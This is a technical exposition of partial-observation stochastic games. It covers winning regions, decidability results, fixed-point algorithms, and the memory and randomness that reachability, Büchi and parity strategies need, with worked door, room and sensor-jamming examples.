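Information also has a larger effect when the reacher must visit a state infinitely often than when one visit is enough. In a repeating door game, a coin puts the token in $x$ or $y$, the right door takes it back to the start for another toss, and the wrong door leads to the trap. The reacher wants to visit the start infinitely often. If he cannot see the token, he avoids the trap for $n$ tosses with probability $2^{-n}$, so the avoider wins almost surely without doing anything. If he can see it, he wins surely. Letting the reacher see the token therefore removes the start from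 the avoider's almost-sure winning region, which could not happen when the reacher needed only one visit.

The earlier proof does not apply because the avoider never loses a co-Büchi game in any particular round. A blind reacher could get lucky forever, but only with probability zero, so the avoider wins almost surely but not surely. All eight entries can therefore change for Büchi goals. As in the table, the player who learns more can gain winning starts and the opponent can lose them, and this now also holds for the entries marked "unchanged".

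### Questions no algorithm can answer

When the target must be visited only once, which of the three types a start belongs to depends only on which moves are possible, not on their exact probabilities. Exact probabilities do matter for positive winning with a Büchi goal. In the earlier game, a blind reacher presses a button, waits $n$ rounds and presses again, and the odds of the target against the trap are $x^n$ to $(1-x)^n$. Now suppose the token returns to the start after each visit to the target. If $x > 1/2$, the reacher can make his waits longer and longer, keep the total risk of the trap below 1, and visit the target infinitely often with positive probability. If $x \le 1/2$, each further visit has probability at most 1/2 however long he waits, so he visits infinitely often with probability 0.

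No algorithm can decide whether a player who sees nothing and plays alone can visit a set infinitely often with positive probability, or whether the player can almost surely visit it only finitely often. This follows from an undecidability result that Christel Baier, Nathalie Bertrand and Marcus Größer proved in 2008 for automata that read an infinite word and move at random. Carayol and colleagues translate that result into games by treating the player's sequence of actions as the word.

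The table gives the status of each problem. In the first two columns, players may use randomised strategies and each sees only part of the game. The last column covers the case Carayol and colleagues study, in which a player must use a pure strategy against an opponent who sees everything.

| The player wants to visit the set | Almost surely | Positively | Positively, with a pure strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
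| At least once | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| Never | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| Infinitely often | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Only finitely often | undecidable | decidable | undecidable |

The decidable entry in the last row is easy to explain when there is only one player. Gripon and Serre show that the player can use the same strategy as for avoiding the set altogether, which is to act at random for a while and then play as if the token were in some safe state. The only difference is that visits to the set before the switch do no harm, since there are only finitely many of them.

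### Parity goals

Many software requirements combine both kinds of repetition. A printer, for example, should print infinitely often if users send jobs infinitely often. *Parity* goals cover all requirements of this type. Each state has a priority, a whole number from 0 upwards, and the player wins if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For the printer, printing has priority 0, receiving a job has priority 1 and everything else has priority 2. Büchi goals use priorities 0 and 1, and co-Büchi goals use 1 and 2.

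For parity goals under partial observation, deciding whether a player can win almost surely is undecidable, as is deciding whether the player can win with positive probability. Both problems become decidable if the player must use a finite-memory strategy. In *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2014) prove that they are then EXPTIME-complete when the player sees part of the state and the opponent sees everything. This is the same complexity as for a lone player with partial observation, and the best earlier method took doubly exponential time. If a finite-memory strategy wins, one with at most exponentially many memory states also wins, and it makes no difference whether the opponent's memory is finite or infinite.

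In the repeated button game, a reacher with finite memory cannot keep lengthening his waits, so each further visit to the target carries at least a fixed positive risk of falling into the trap. He therefore visits the target infinitely often with probability 0 for every $x$ between 0 and 1, and the exact value of $x$ no longer matters.

To remove chance from the game, Chatterjee and colleagues replace each random move with a few extra steps in which the opponent and a third player, who helps the first, choose what happens. The first player can surely win the new game if and only if that player has a finite-memory strategy that wins the original almost surely. Chatterjee and colleagues then solve the new game with automata that read infinite trees.

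The restriction helps less when the opponent also sees only part of the state. If the opponent may use infinite memory, the problem is undecidable again, because it includes the case where the first player has no choices and the question is what an opponent with partial observation can achieve alone. If both players must use finite memory, Chatterjee and colleagues list the problem as open.

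## Algorithms that compute the winning regions

When the reacher needs to visit the target only once, two computations sort every starting belief into the three types. One finds the beliefs from which the avoider wins surely, and the other those from which the reacher wins almost surely. From every remaining belief, both players win positively. The computations depend only on which moves and signals are possible, not on how likely they are.

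Finding the avoider's region takes exponential time in the number of states, as does finding the reacher's region if the avoider sees everything. If both players see only part of the game, finding the reacher's region takes doubly exponential time.

### The avoider's region

Suppose the avoider's belief is $L$, she plays $j$, and she receives a signal $d$, which records $j$. Her new belief is

$$\mathcal{B}(L,d) = \{\, l \in K : q(d,l \mid k,i,j) > 0 \ \text{ for some } k \in L,\ i \in I \,\},$$

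where $q$ is the table of probabilities summed over the reacher's signals. Bertrand and colleagues turn the elimination procedure of the previous section into an operator $\Phi$. It takes a collection $\mathcal{L}$ of beliefs and keeps a belief if some action leads only to beliefs that are also in $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\Phi(\mathcal{L}) = \{\, L \in \mathcal{L} : \text{for some } j,\ \mathcal{B}(L,d) \in \mathcal{L} \text{ for every } d \text{ that can follow } j \text{ from } L \,\}.$$

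The computation starts with all non-empty sets of non-target states and applies $\Phi$ until nothing changes. In the room game, it runs as follows:

| After pass | Kept if she cannot see the room | Kept if she can see it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\{u\}, \{v\}, \{u,v\}$ | $\{u\}, \{v\}, \{u,v\}$ |
| 1 | $\{u\}, \{v\}$ | $\{u\}, \{v\}$ |
| 2 | $\{v\}$ | $\{u\}, \{v\}$ |
| 3 | none | |

Without sight, all three beliefs drop out, as the previous section explained. With sight, playing $a$ in $u$ leads to $\{u\}$ or $\{v\}$ but never to $\{u,v\}$, and the computation stops after the second pass. The belief $\{u,v\}$ still drops out at the start, because she would have to act before her first look at the room.

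As shown earlier, the final collection contains exactly the beliefs from which she wins surely. From any belief in the collection, she always has an action that leads to another belief in it. From a belief removed in pass $n$, some course of play reaches the target within $n$ rounds.

A game with $n$ non-target states has $2^n-1$ beliefs to test, about a million for 20 states and about a trillion for 40. Every pass except the last removes at least one belief, so the total time is exponential in $n$. If the avoider sees the state and knows where play starts, only the $n$ beliefs with a single state can occur, and the time is polynomial.

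Sometimes many passes are necessary. In the earlier example with four loops and 17 states, the blind avoider's starting belief drops out only in pass 210.

Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithm stores only the largest surviving beliefs. These form an *antichain*, meaning that none contains another. They are enough to recover the whole collection because a smaller belief is never worse for the player who holds it, so every non-empty subset of a surviving belief also survives. In the room game without sight, the algorithm stores $\{u,v\}$, then $\{u\}$ and $\{v\}$, then $\{v\}$, then nothing. With 20 states, it initially stores one belief instead of 1,048,575. But an antichain over 20 states can have up to 184,756 members, and the worst case remains exponential.

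### The reacher's region when the avoider sees everything

To win almost surely, the reacher must never risk a belief from which he can no longer win almost surely, and he must always have some chance of getting closer to the target. Whether an action is too risky depends on his whole belief, because the token could be in any state of it, but whether the action makes progress depends on the token's actual state. The algorithm therefore works with pairs $(L,k)$, where $L$ is his belief and $k \in L$ is the actual state.

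It has two loops, one inside the other. The outer loop maintains a set $Y$ of pairs, which at first contains all of them. Call an action *allowed* at $L$ if, for every $k \in L$ and whatever the avoider and chance do, the next pair is still in $Y$. The inner loop then builds up a set $X$ of pairs from which he can make progress:

- It begins with the pairs whose state is a target.
- It adds a pair $(L,k)$ from $Y$ if, for each action of the avoider, the reacher has an allowed action that gives a positive probability of moving to a pair already in $X$.
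- When there are no more pairs to add, $X$ becomes the new $Y$.

The outer loop repeats this until $Y$ stops shrinking. Logicians write the result as a nested fixed point,

$$W = \nu Y.\ \mu X.\ \big(\text{Target} \cup \text{Progress}(Y,X)\big),$$

where $\text{Progress}(Y,X)$ is the set of pairs that meet the condition in the second step. The symbol $\nu$ stands for starting with everything and shrinking, and $\mu$ for starting with nothing and growing.

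Chatterjee and colleagues developed this algorithm for games in which the avoider sees the reacher's action before replying, so a single allowed action must make progress against all her replies. They also assume that the reacher notices when the token reaches the target.

In the door game, the reacher cannot see whether the token is in $x$ or $y$, and the wrong door leads to a trap:

| Outer pass | Allowed at $\{x,y\}$ | Pairs that the inner loop adds to the target | Pairs that drop out |
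|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a$ and $b$ | $(\{x\},x)$, $(\{y\},y)$, $(\{x,y\},x)$, $(\{x,y\},y)$ | the trap |
| 2 | nothing | $(\{x\},x)$, $(\{y\},y)$ | $(\{x,y\},x)$, $(\{x,y\},y)$ |
| 3 | nothing | $(\{x\},x)$, $(\{y\},y)$ | none |

In the first pass every pair is still in $Y$, so he may choose either door, and from either state one door leads to the target. Once the trap is no longer in $Y$, both doors are too risky at $\{x,y\}$, door $a$ because the token may be in $y$ and door $b$ because it may be in $x$. The beliefs $\{x\}$ and $\{y\}$ remain. If he can see the token, he never has to act on the belief $\{x,y\}$, so he wins from the start.

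Hide-or-Run is an example in which the avoider makes choices. Both players see the state, so each belief is a single state. In the first pass, the hiding runner can make progress whatever the thrower does, because running works if she waits and hiding works if she throws. The algorithm removes only the state after a hit. In the second pass, running is no longer allowed because she might throw and hit him, and hiding makes no progress if she waits. The algorithm therefore removes the hiding place, leaving only the state in which he is home.

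By contrast, no state drops out in an example that Chatterjee and colleagues use. The avoider secretly chooses one of two states, and the reacher guesses which. A right guess leads to the target and a wrong guess leads back to the start, each after one more move. The inner loop first adds the state after a right guess, then the two hidden states, then the start, and finally the state after a wrong guess. The reacher wins almost surely by flipping a coin for each guess, and from any state he reaches the target within four moves with probability at least 1/2.

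The same reasoning works in general. If the reacher picks uniformly at random among his allowed actions, play never leaves $W$. A pair has rank $m$ if the inner loop added it in step $m$, and target pairs have rank 0. If $\eta$ is the smallest positive probability in the table, the rank falls in each round with probability at least $\eta/|I|$. If the highest rank is $M$, he therefore reaches the target from any pair in $W$ within $M$ rounds with probability at least $(\eta/|I|)^M$. If he doesn't, play is still in $W$, so he has at least the same chance in the next $M$ rounds.

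It remains to show that the algorithm never discards a pair from which he can win almost surely. An almost-surely winning strategy never gives positive probability to an action that might lead to a belief from which he cannot win almost surely, because the token might be in a state where an avoider who sees everything could make the action lead to that belief. So the strategy uses only allowed actions, even if $Y$ contains only the pairs with winning beliefs. If the inner loop left some of these pairs out, the avoider could keep play among them forever, away from the target.

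There are $n2^{n-1}$ pairs of a non-target state and a belief of non-target states. The running time is quadratic in the number of pairs, so the problem is in EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. If the reacher must visit the target infinitely often, the only change is that he must also have an allowed action at a target pair for that pair to count.

### Why exponential time is necessary

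Chatterjee and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. They start from an alternating Turing machine, in which two players take turns choosing the next step and one of them wants the machine to accept its input. Deciding who wins on a tape of polynomial length is as hard as any problem in EXPTIME. They turn this contest into a reachability game whose target is the accepting state. The reacher plays the side that wants the machine to accept. He sees every step the avoider chooses, but one part of the state is hidden from him.

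The game cannot store the tape in its states, because a tape of 50 cells with three possible symbols per cell has $3^{50}$, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$, possible contents. So the reacher has to remember the tape himself and announce the symbol under the machine's head before each step. At the start, the avoider secretly chooses one cell to watch. The hidden part of the state records only that cell's number and current symbol, which makes 150 possibilities for 50 cells. If the reacher announces a wrong symbol for the watched cell, the token goes to a trap.

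The reacher doesn't know which cell his opponent is watching, so a false announcement about any cell might make him lose. Randomising doesn't help, because even a small probability of lying gives him a small probability of falling into the trap. He wins almost surely if and only if he can make the machine accept while reporting the tape truthfully.

If the player could see the state, the same question would take polynomial time to answer. Computer scientists have proved that some problems in EXPTIME have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the jump from polynomial to exponential time does not depend on a conjecture.

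### The reacher's region when both players see only part

An avoider who only partly observes the game may know neither where the token is nor what the reacher believes. Deciding whether she can be safe from a given position is then a problem with imperfect information. Bertrand and colleagues solve it by running the avoider's algorithm inside a loop.

The loop builds, stage by stage, the list of beliefs that the reacher must avoid, which the previous section described. Call these beliefs forbidden and the list $\mathcal{F}$. For each list, Bertrand and colleagues define a stricter game with the same moves and signals, in which the reacher also loses if his pessimistic belief is on the list before the token has visited the target. In these terms, the stages are:

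$$\mathcal{F}_0 = \emptyset, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{n+1} = \{\, L : \text{the avoider wins positively from } L \text{ when } \mathcal{F}_n \text{ is forbidden} \,\}.$$

Each stage uses a larger game whose states are the pairs $(k,L)$ of the token's position and the reacher's belief. In this game, the reacher plays at random among the actions that cannot lead him to a forbidden belief. Running the avoider's algorithm on her beliefs about the pairs then finds the refuges for that stage. Once the list stops growing, the reacher wins almost surely from every belief not on it.

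We can join the two running examples into a game with several stages by making the wrong door in the door game lead to room $u$ of the room game instead of to the trap. The reacher cannot see which door is right, and the avoider may or may not see which room the token is in.

| After stage | Smallest forbidden beliefs if she cannot see the rooms | Smallest forbidden beliefs if she can |
|---|---|---|
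| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | none | $\{u\}, \{v\}$ |
| 2 | | $\{u\}, \{v\}, \{x,y\}$ |

The algorithm can list only the smallest forbidden beliefs, because any belief that contains a forbidden one is also forbidden. If the avoider cannot see the rooms, she cannot be sure of safety anywhere, so the list stays empty. The reacher wins almost surely from $\{x,y\}$ by opening either door and, if it was the wrong one, then winning the room game. If she can see the rooms, both rooms are refuges, so the first stage adds $\{u\}$ and $\{v\}$ to the list. Either door may then leave him with the forbidden belief $\{u\}$, so the second stage adds $\{x,y\}$.

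Each stage that changes the list adds at least one belief, so there are at most $2^n$ stages. The expensive part is what happens within a stage. The avoider's beliefs are now sets of pairs, and with $n2^{n-1}$ pairs there can be more than $2^{n2^{n-1}-1}$ such sets. The next table gives the largest number of beliefs about the pairs that she might hold, depending on who sees what:

| Non-target states | Both see only part | She can work out all his signals | She sees everything | He sees the state |
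|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,095 | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| 4 | 4.3 billion | 65 | 32 | 15 |
| 5 | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 211 | 80 | 31 |

An avoider who can work out all of the reacher's signals knows his belief $L$, so she is uncertain only about which state in $L$ the token occupies. There are $3^n-2^n$ possible combinations of $L$ and the set of states she considers possible. If she sees everything, she knows both the token's state and his belief, as in the one-sided algorithm. If he sees the state instead, his belief is always a single state, and she has to track only the token's position. In all three cases, the number of possibilities grows exponentially instead of doubly exponentially. *Qualitative Determinacy and Decidability of Stochastic Games with Signals* also reports lower complexity for some games in which one player is better informed than the other.

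Gripon and Serre prove that a reacher who can win almost surely can do so by choosing a set of actions for each of his beliefs and picking uniformly from that set. Another method, simple but slow, is therefore to try every such strategy and test each for refuges the avoider can reach. With two actions there are three non-empty sets of actions to choose from, so a game with 3 non-target states has at most $3^7 = 2{,}187$ such strategies. With 5 non-target states the bound is about $6 \times 10^{14}$.

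They also prove that deciding whether the reacher wins almost surely is complete for 2-EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. This holds whether he must visit the target once or infinitely often. No exponential-time algorithm can therefore solve every game. The theorem assumes that players see their own actions. An earlier version also covered players who do not, but Chatterjee and Doyen found a mistake in that part.

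### Reusing a region when the game changes

Engineers usually solve a game more than once, because they add a sensor, find out that an opponent has more options than they thought, or compare several designs. Better information and extra moves change each winning region in a known direction, so part of the old answer often remains valid.

The easiest way to reduce the computation is to first solve the game as if everyone saw everything. If the reacher cannot win almost surely from a state even when it sees everything, no belief that contains this state is winning. *Synthesizing Attack-Aware Control and Active Sensing Strategies under Reactive Sensor Attacks* (Udupa, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) uses this in sensor-jamming games like the one described earlier, between a defender and an attacker who sees everything. Its algorithm solves the fully visible game, discards every position from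 which the attacker wins with positive probability, and then runs the two nested loops on the rest.

In the door game, this step removes the trap immediately and saves the first outer pass. The saving can be much larger, since removing 5 of 20 states cuts the number of beliefs from 1,048,575 to 32,767.

The outer loop can start from any set that contains the final answer, because it only removes pairs that do not belong there. When the avoider gains moves, the reacher's region can only shrink, so the old region is a valid starting point. Udupa and colleagues solve an eight-state example for three attackers. State $s_6$ leads at random to $s_0$, $s_1$, $s_2$ or $s_7$. From $s_1$, one action leads to the goal and another to a dead end, and their effects are swapped in $s_7$, so the defender faces a door game.

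| Attacker can jam | Starting states from which the defender wins almost surely | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | $s_0, s_1, s_2, s_6, s_7$ | 4.3 seconds |
| one of two particular sensors | $s_0, s_1, s_2, s_6, s_7$ | 6.5 seconds |
| any one sensor | $s_0, s_1, s_2, s_7$ | 14.1 seconds |

In $s_6$, the defender has four combinations of sensors to choose from. Three work if there is no attack, but only two work against the limited attacker, so the defender may have to change strategy even though the winning region stays the same. The attacker who can jam any sensor defeats both of these by jamming sensor A. The defender then cannot tell $s_1$ from $s_7$ or from $s_2$, so $s_6$ drops out of the region.

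If only the reacher's signals improve, the avoider's region stays the same, as shown earlier. Someone choosing among ten sensors for the reacher can therefore compute the avoider's region once and rule out every start in it for all ten.

A growing region also allows a shortcut. Any belief from which the reacher could already win almost surely remains winning, so the algorithm can treat it as a target, and only the remaining beliefs need testing. The savings for different changes are:

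| Change | Avoider's sure region | Reacher's almost-sure region |
|---|---|---|
| His signals improve | keep it as it is | treat old winning beliefs as targets |
| He gains a move, or she loses one | start $\Phi$ from the old region | treat old winning beliefs as targets |
| Her signals improve, or she gains a move | keep its beliefs and test the others | rule out beliefs that were not winning before |

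### Removing moves as data arrive

Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea in *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* to machines whose behaviour engineers know only from measurements. Their example is a car that must pass through a gate and then reach a target. They divide its surroundings into cells and treat all uncertainty about its motion as an opponent's moves. A controller that wins this game steers the real car to the target with probability 1.

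Each measurement records a position, a control input and the next position. Sağlam and colleagues assume known limits on the noise and on how quickly the car's response can change with position. Suppose that, for the same input, responses at two positions differ by at most the distance between them, and the noise is at most 0.1 in either direction. If a car at 2.0 moved to 3.0, a car at 2.2 would end up between 2.6 and 3.4. If another measurement shows that a car at 2.3 moved to 3.4, the lower limit rises to 3.1. If a wall stands just below 3.0, the second measurement rules out a crash.

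In the game, this measurement removes one of the opponent's moves. More data can only remove such moves or add outcomes that must eventually happen if the car keeps trying. Both changes help the controller, so the winning region can only grow.

One algorithm gives each state a rank and adjusts the ranks until they satisfy certain conditions. The final ranks determine the winning region. The algorithm solves the game from the opponent's side, where new data can only raise the ranks. The old ranks are therefore never too high, and the algorithm can continue from them instead of starting again. In the reported case studies, this was considerably faster than solving the game again after every batch of data.

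In games with perfect information, each rank belongs to a state, but with hidden information it belongs to a pair of a belief and a state. Removing a move mostly preserves how beliefs change, whereas adding a sensor changes which beliefs can occur. A pair such as $(\{x,y\},x)$ may never arise in the new game, in which case its rank is useless. Beliefs that were winning in the old game are still winning in the new one.

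### Messages without a size limit

All these algorithms assume that a player receives one of finitely many signals in each round. This assumption fails in *full-information protocols*, in which several observers watch a system and can send messages to the one player who acts. Each message reveals everything its sender has learned so far. The longer play lasts, the more a single message can contain, so no finite set of signals is large enough.

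Doyen handles such games by specifying directly which histories of play look the same to the player. The method works for games he calls *regular*, in which a machine with finite memory can read a history and assign it one of finitely many abstract states. If histories $h$ and $h'$ have the same abstract state and the player could mistake $h$ for some history with abstract state $p$, then the player must also be able to mistake $h'$ for some history with abstract state $p$. In ordinary games with signals, the abstract state is the pair of the player's belief and the real state.

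The algorithm is again a nested fixed point,

$$Y_* = \nu Y.\ \mu X.\ \mathrm{int}(Y) \cap \big(\mathrm{Pre}(X) \cup P_F\big).$$

$P_F$ contains the abstract states in which the player has already won. $\mathrm{Pre}(X)$ contains those from which he has an action that leads to $X$ whatever the opponent does. The calculation also covers pairs of an abstract state and an action, and $\mathrm{int}(Y)$ keeps an item only if everything that looks the same to the player is also in $Y$. So $\mathrm{int}$ removes an action that is safe in the real state but unsafe in one that looks the same, as the allowed actions did earlier.

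The running time is quadratic in the number of abstract states. Doyen proves that the abstract state determines whether the player can win almost surely, whatever history led to it. Without this, the algorithm's answer for an abstract state might be correct for some histories and wrong for others.

The number of abstract states can be very large. With $k$ observers, the problem is complete for $(k+1)$-EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in time bounded by a tower of $k+1$ exponentials, which is doubly exponential time for one observer. As before, the lower bound comes from simulating a Turing machine, and the player loses with positive probability if he simulates it incorrectly.

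If the player must use a pure strategy, he can solve a regular game for any goal by replacing it with a finite game in which he sees everything. Ordinary games with signals have a similar translation for randomised strategies, which preserves the probability of every goal, but Doyen gives a regular game that has no such translation. For randomised strategies in regular games, the nested fixed point still gives the right answer when the player must reach a target once or infinitely often. For other goals, one cannot simply solve the finite game and translate the strategy back to the regular game.

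## How much memory and randomness a winning strategy needs

When the reacher learns more, he may be able to win from new starting positions, but winning from them may require much more complicated strategies than any he used before. The complexity depends on what each player sees and whether the reacher can randomise.

The memory of a strategy is its number of memory states. A *memoryless* strategy has one state and acts on the latest observation alone, while a *belief-based* strategy stores only the player's current belief. Chatterjee and Doyen distinguish three kinds of reacher. The first randomises and sees which action came out. The second gives an outside device a probability distribution and never learns which action it picked. The third uses only pure strategies, and they include it because a controller may have no source of true randomness. An ordinary computer generates random numbers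 with a deterministic program, so an opponent with unlimited knowledge could predict them.

The table shows how much memory each of them needs. "Tower" means a tower of exponentials, $2^{2^{2^{\cdot^{\cdot}}}}$, whose height grows with the size of the game. Computer scientists call such growth *non-elementary*.

| Reacher | Wants to win | Avoider sees everything | Reacher sees everything | Both see only part |
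|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomises, sees his actions | positively | none | none | none |
| | almost surely | exponential (belief is enough) | none | exponential (belief is enough) |
| Randomises, does not see his actions | positively | none | none | none |
| | almost surely | exponential (belief is not enough) | none | finite, but at least a tower |
| Pure strategies only | positively | exponential (belief is not enough) | tower | finite, but at least a tower |
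| | almost surely | exponential (belief is not enough) | tower | finite, but at least a tower |

Some entries are easy to explain. A randomising reacher who can win with positive probability can do so by playing uniformly at random, as described earlier, which takes no memory. If the reacher sees everything, his belief is always a single state, so a belief-based strategy needs no memory.

### When the belief is not enough

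In Chatterjee and Doyen's first example, the avoider secretly puts the token in state 1 or state 2 and then has no more decisions to make. The reacher sees nothing until the token reaches the target. Action $a$ takes the token from state 1 to the target with probability 1/2, and action $b$ does the same from state 2. Otherwise the token stays where it is.

No action lets the reacher rule out either state, so his belief stays $\{1,2\}$. A pure belief-based strategy must therefore play the same action forever. If that action is $a$, the avoider puts the token in state 2 and the reacher never gets to the target. If the reacher alternates $a$ and $b$ instead, he plays the right action every second round, and the chance that he hasn't reached the target after $2n$ rounds is at most $2^{-n}$. To alternate, he has to remember his last action, which his belief doesn't record.

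A reacher who can randomise doesn't need this extra memory. If he flips a fair coin in each round, he has a 1/4 chance of succeeding each time. The chance that he still hasn't succeeded after 20 rounds is about 1 in 315, compared with 1 in 1,024 if he alternates.

The same can happen without an opponent. In an example from Carayol and colleagues, a lone player's belief always equals the player's current observation. After the first action, a pure belief-based strategy can only repeat the same two actions in turn, and it reaches the target with probability 1/2. Playing $a, a, a, b$ reaches it every time.

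### Keeping track of what is still owed

To find pure strategies against an avoider who sees everything, Chatterjee and Doyen pair the reacher's belief $s$ with a set $o \subseteq s$ of states that are still owed a chance of reaching the target. The pairs are the states of a new game, in which both players see everything and chance plays no part. One round goes like this:

- The reacher chooses an action $a$ and a set $u$ of states, called the witness set. For every state in $o$ and every action of the avoider, at least one possible next state must be in $u$.
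- The avoider, who now also decides what chance does, chooses an observation $\gamma$ that could follow. (Here $\gamma$ stands for the set of states that look that way to the reacher.)
- The pair $(s,o)$ changes to $(s',o')$, where

$$s' = (\mathrm{Post}_a(s) \cap \gamma) \setminus T, \qquad o' = \begin{cases} (\mathrm{Post}_a(o) \cap \gamma \cap u) \setminus T & \text{if } o \neq \emptyset, \\ s' & \text{if } o = \emptyset. \end{cases}$$

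$\mathrm{Post}_a(s)$ is the set of states the token can move to from $s$ when he plays $a$. He uses $u$ to specify the lucky outcomes he is relying on. A state leaves $o$ once its lucky outcome is the target, and when $o$ is empty, the next round refills it with his whole belief. He wins the new game if $o$ becomes empty infinitely often. He has a surely winning strategy in the new game exactly when he has a pure almost-surely winning strategy in the original game.

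In the example, the new game can go as follows:

| Round | Belief $s$ | Still owed $o$ | Action | Witness set $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\{1,2\}$ | $\{1,2\}$ | $a$ | target, 2 |
| 2 | $\{1,2\}$ | $\{2\}$ | $b$ | target |
| 3 | $\{1,2\}$ | none | either | any |
| 4 | $\{1,2\}$ | $\{1,2\}$ | $a$ | target, 2 |

If he played $a$ in every round, $o$ would stay at $\{2\}$ forever, because $a$ does nothing in state 2.

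If he can win the new game, he can do so by looking only at the current pair, so $o$ becomes empty at least once every $n$ rounds, where $n$ is the number of pairs. Each time it does, play from every state that was in his belief at the last refill has had at least a fixed positive chance of reaching the target. As in the refuge test, the probability of never reaching it is therefore zero.

Conversely, suppose a pure strategy wins almost surely in the original game. A course of play has rank 0 if it has reached the target, and rank $i$ if, whatever the avoider does next, at least one possible continuation has a lower rank. Every course that can occur has a rank, because otherwise the avoider could keep play among unranked courses forever. In the new game, the reacher puts into $u$ the next states that lower the rank. The highest rank in $o$ then falls in every round until $o$ is empty.

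Each state is either outside the belief, in the belief only, or in the belief and still owed, so there are at most $3^{|K|}$ pairs, and that many memory states are always enough. Chatterjee and Doyen give a sharper bound. The reacher's belief contains only states that look the same to him, so he needs at most $\sum_\gamma 3^{|\gamma|}$ memory states, where each $\gamma$ is a set of states that look the same to him and $|\gamma|$ is its size. With 12 states that all look alike, the bound is $3^{12} = 531{,}441$. If a sensor sorts the same 12 states into four groups of three, it is $4 \cdot 3^3 = 108$. To win positively, he needs to empty $o$ only once and can forget $s$, so the bounds drop to 4,096 and 32.

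Some games do require exponential memory. Deciding whether he has a pure winning strategy is EXPTIME-complete, both for positive and for almost-sure winning.

The reacher's belief still determines whether he can win, even though he can't choose his actions from it alone. In the method of Carayol and colleagues, at the start of each block of $N$ rounds he picks a plan for the block based on his belief. The plan has a positive chance of reaching the target and never leads to a belief from which he can't win. He needs the extra memory to keep track of his place in the plan. In the example with two states, $N$ is 2 and the plan is to play $a$ and then $b$.

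### A reacher who sees everything

A reacher limited to pure strategies can need far more memory when he sees everything, because he has to keep the avoider from guessing his moves.

Chatterjee and Doyen first show that the reacher may have to remember what the avoider believes. In their example, the avoider sees nothing and starts by playing $a$ or $b$. After $a$, the token goes to state 1 or 2 with equal probability, and after $b$ to state 2 or 3. State 1 leads to the left and state 3 to the right, while in state 2 the reacher chooses the side. The avoider then names a side. If the token is on that side, it goes to the target, and otherwise the game starts again.

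If she began with $a$, he must go right from state 2, because if he went left, the token would certainly be on the left and she could stay safe forever by naming the right. If she began with $b$, he must go left. He sees that the token is in state 2, but he also has to remember how she began. If he remembers and moves accordingly, she names the token's side with probability 1/2 each time, and he wins almost surely. If he can randomise, he can flip a coin in state 2 and remember nothing, and she then names the token's side with probability at least 1/4.

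He may also have to count. Suppose he has to win $n$ rounds of the matching game in a row, where he wins a round if the players choose different actions. If only one course of play fits what the avoider has seen, she knows which action his pure strategy prescribes and can copy it. He therefore needs several courses of play that look the same to her. Before the matching rounds, he can toss a fair coin as often as he likes, and only he sees the results. If he tosses it $n$ times and uses the results as his $n$ actions, there are $2^n$ courses of play that she can't tell apart. Whatever she plays in a matching round, he wins it in half of the courses in which he has won so far, so he wins all $n$ rounds in one of them. With $n=10$, he has to remember which of 1,024 sequences came up.

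If she could see the tosses, no pure strategy would give him a chance of winning. The start is in his winning region only because she can't see them, and any strategy that wins from there must rely on her not seeing them.

### How the memory grows into a tower

The number of courses of play that look the same to the avoider serves as a counter, and each matching round halves it. Chatterjee and Doyen also build a device that raises a counter by one. A hidden coin toss splits one course of play into two, and the reacher chooses his actions so that, whatever the avoider does, one of the two leaves the device and the other returns for another toss.

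The full example has $n$ counters, all starting at zero, and $n$ phases, numbered from $n$ down to 1. In phase $i$, the reacher can raise counter $i$ by one as often as he likes, but each increase halves every higher-numbered counter. After phase 1, every counter halves once more. The avoider then names a counter and escapes if it is at zero, so the reacher has to end with every counter above zero.

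To find how high the counters must be, we work backwards:

| Counter | Times he must raise it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | the final step halves it once |
| 2 | $2 \cdot 2^2 = 8$ | it halves twice in phase 1, and 2 must be left |
| 3 | $8 \cdot 2^8 = 2{,}048$ | it halves 8 times in phase 2, and 8 must be left |
| 4 | $2{,}048 \cdot 2^{2048} = 2^{2059}$ | it halves 2,048 times in phase 3, and 2,048 must be left |

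The last number has 620 digits. Each new counter turns the previous number into an exponent, while the game grows only polynomially. The avoider can see when a phase ends, so it must end at the same time whichever counter the token is in. Otherwise she would learn which counter that is. Failed attempts lead back to the start, so her opponent can try again until he succeeds. Almost-sure winning therefore needs at least as much memory as positive winning.

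Memory the size of a tower of exponentials is also enough. If a randomising reacher can win with positive probability, he has a positive chance of reaching the target within $2^{|K|}$ rounds. A pure strategy can imitate him for those rounds by playing different actions after different courses of play, provided that at least $|I|^{2^{|K|}}$ courses end in each state the avoider considers possible. So the reacher never has to count courses beyond some limit. With three states and two actions, the limit for one state's counter is $2^8 = 256$ if the other two counters are already large enough. If only one of the others is large enough, the limit is $256 \cdot 2^{256}$, which has 80 digits. Each further state adds another exponential.

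Almost-sure winning can take more memory than positive winning, because the avoider may correctly guess where the token is. The reacher handles this by playing in blocks again. At the start of each block, he assumes that she knows the current state, and he follows a plan that has at least a fixed positive chance of success even if she does. He needs one such plan for each state, and a counter to track when the block ends.

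A reacher who can randomise needs none of this memory, because he can flip a new coin in each matching round. With a pure strategy, he has to get his unpredictability from earlier hidden chance moves and remember their outcomes until he needs them.

Randomness can also replace memory outside these games. Henzinger, Prakash and Thejaswini (2025), in *Resolving Nondeterminism with Randomness*, describe a player who bets on one of two paths while an opponent extends them piece by piece. If the chosen path breaks, the player bets again. If some path goes on forever, the player can be sure of settling on one that does by always choosing the path that has lasted longest, which requires remembering the past. Choosing at random after every break also works with probability 1 and needs no memory.

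### A reacher who cannot see his own coin flips

These savings can disappear if the reacher doesn't learn which action his device picked. Chatterjee and Doyen show this by changing an arbitrary game so that the reacher must play every action twice in a row. If the second action differs from the first, the token goes to a trap.

If he sees his actions, he can choose one by a coin flip and then repeat it. If he doesn't see them, his second action may not match the first, so he can be certain of avoiding the trap only if he never randomises. He therefore wins the new game almost surely exactly when he has a pure almost-surely winning strategy in the old one.

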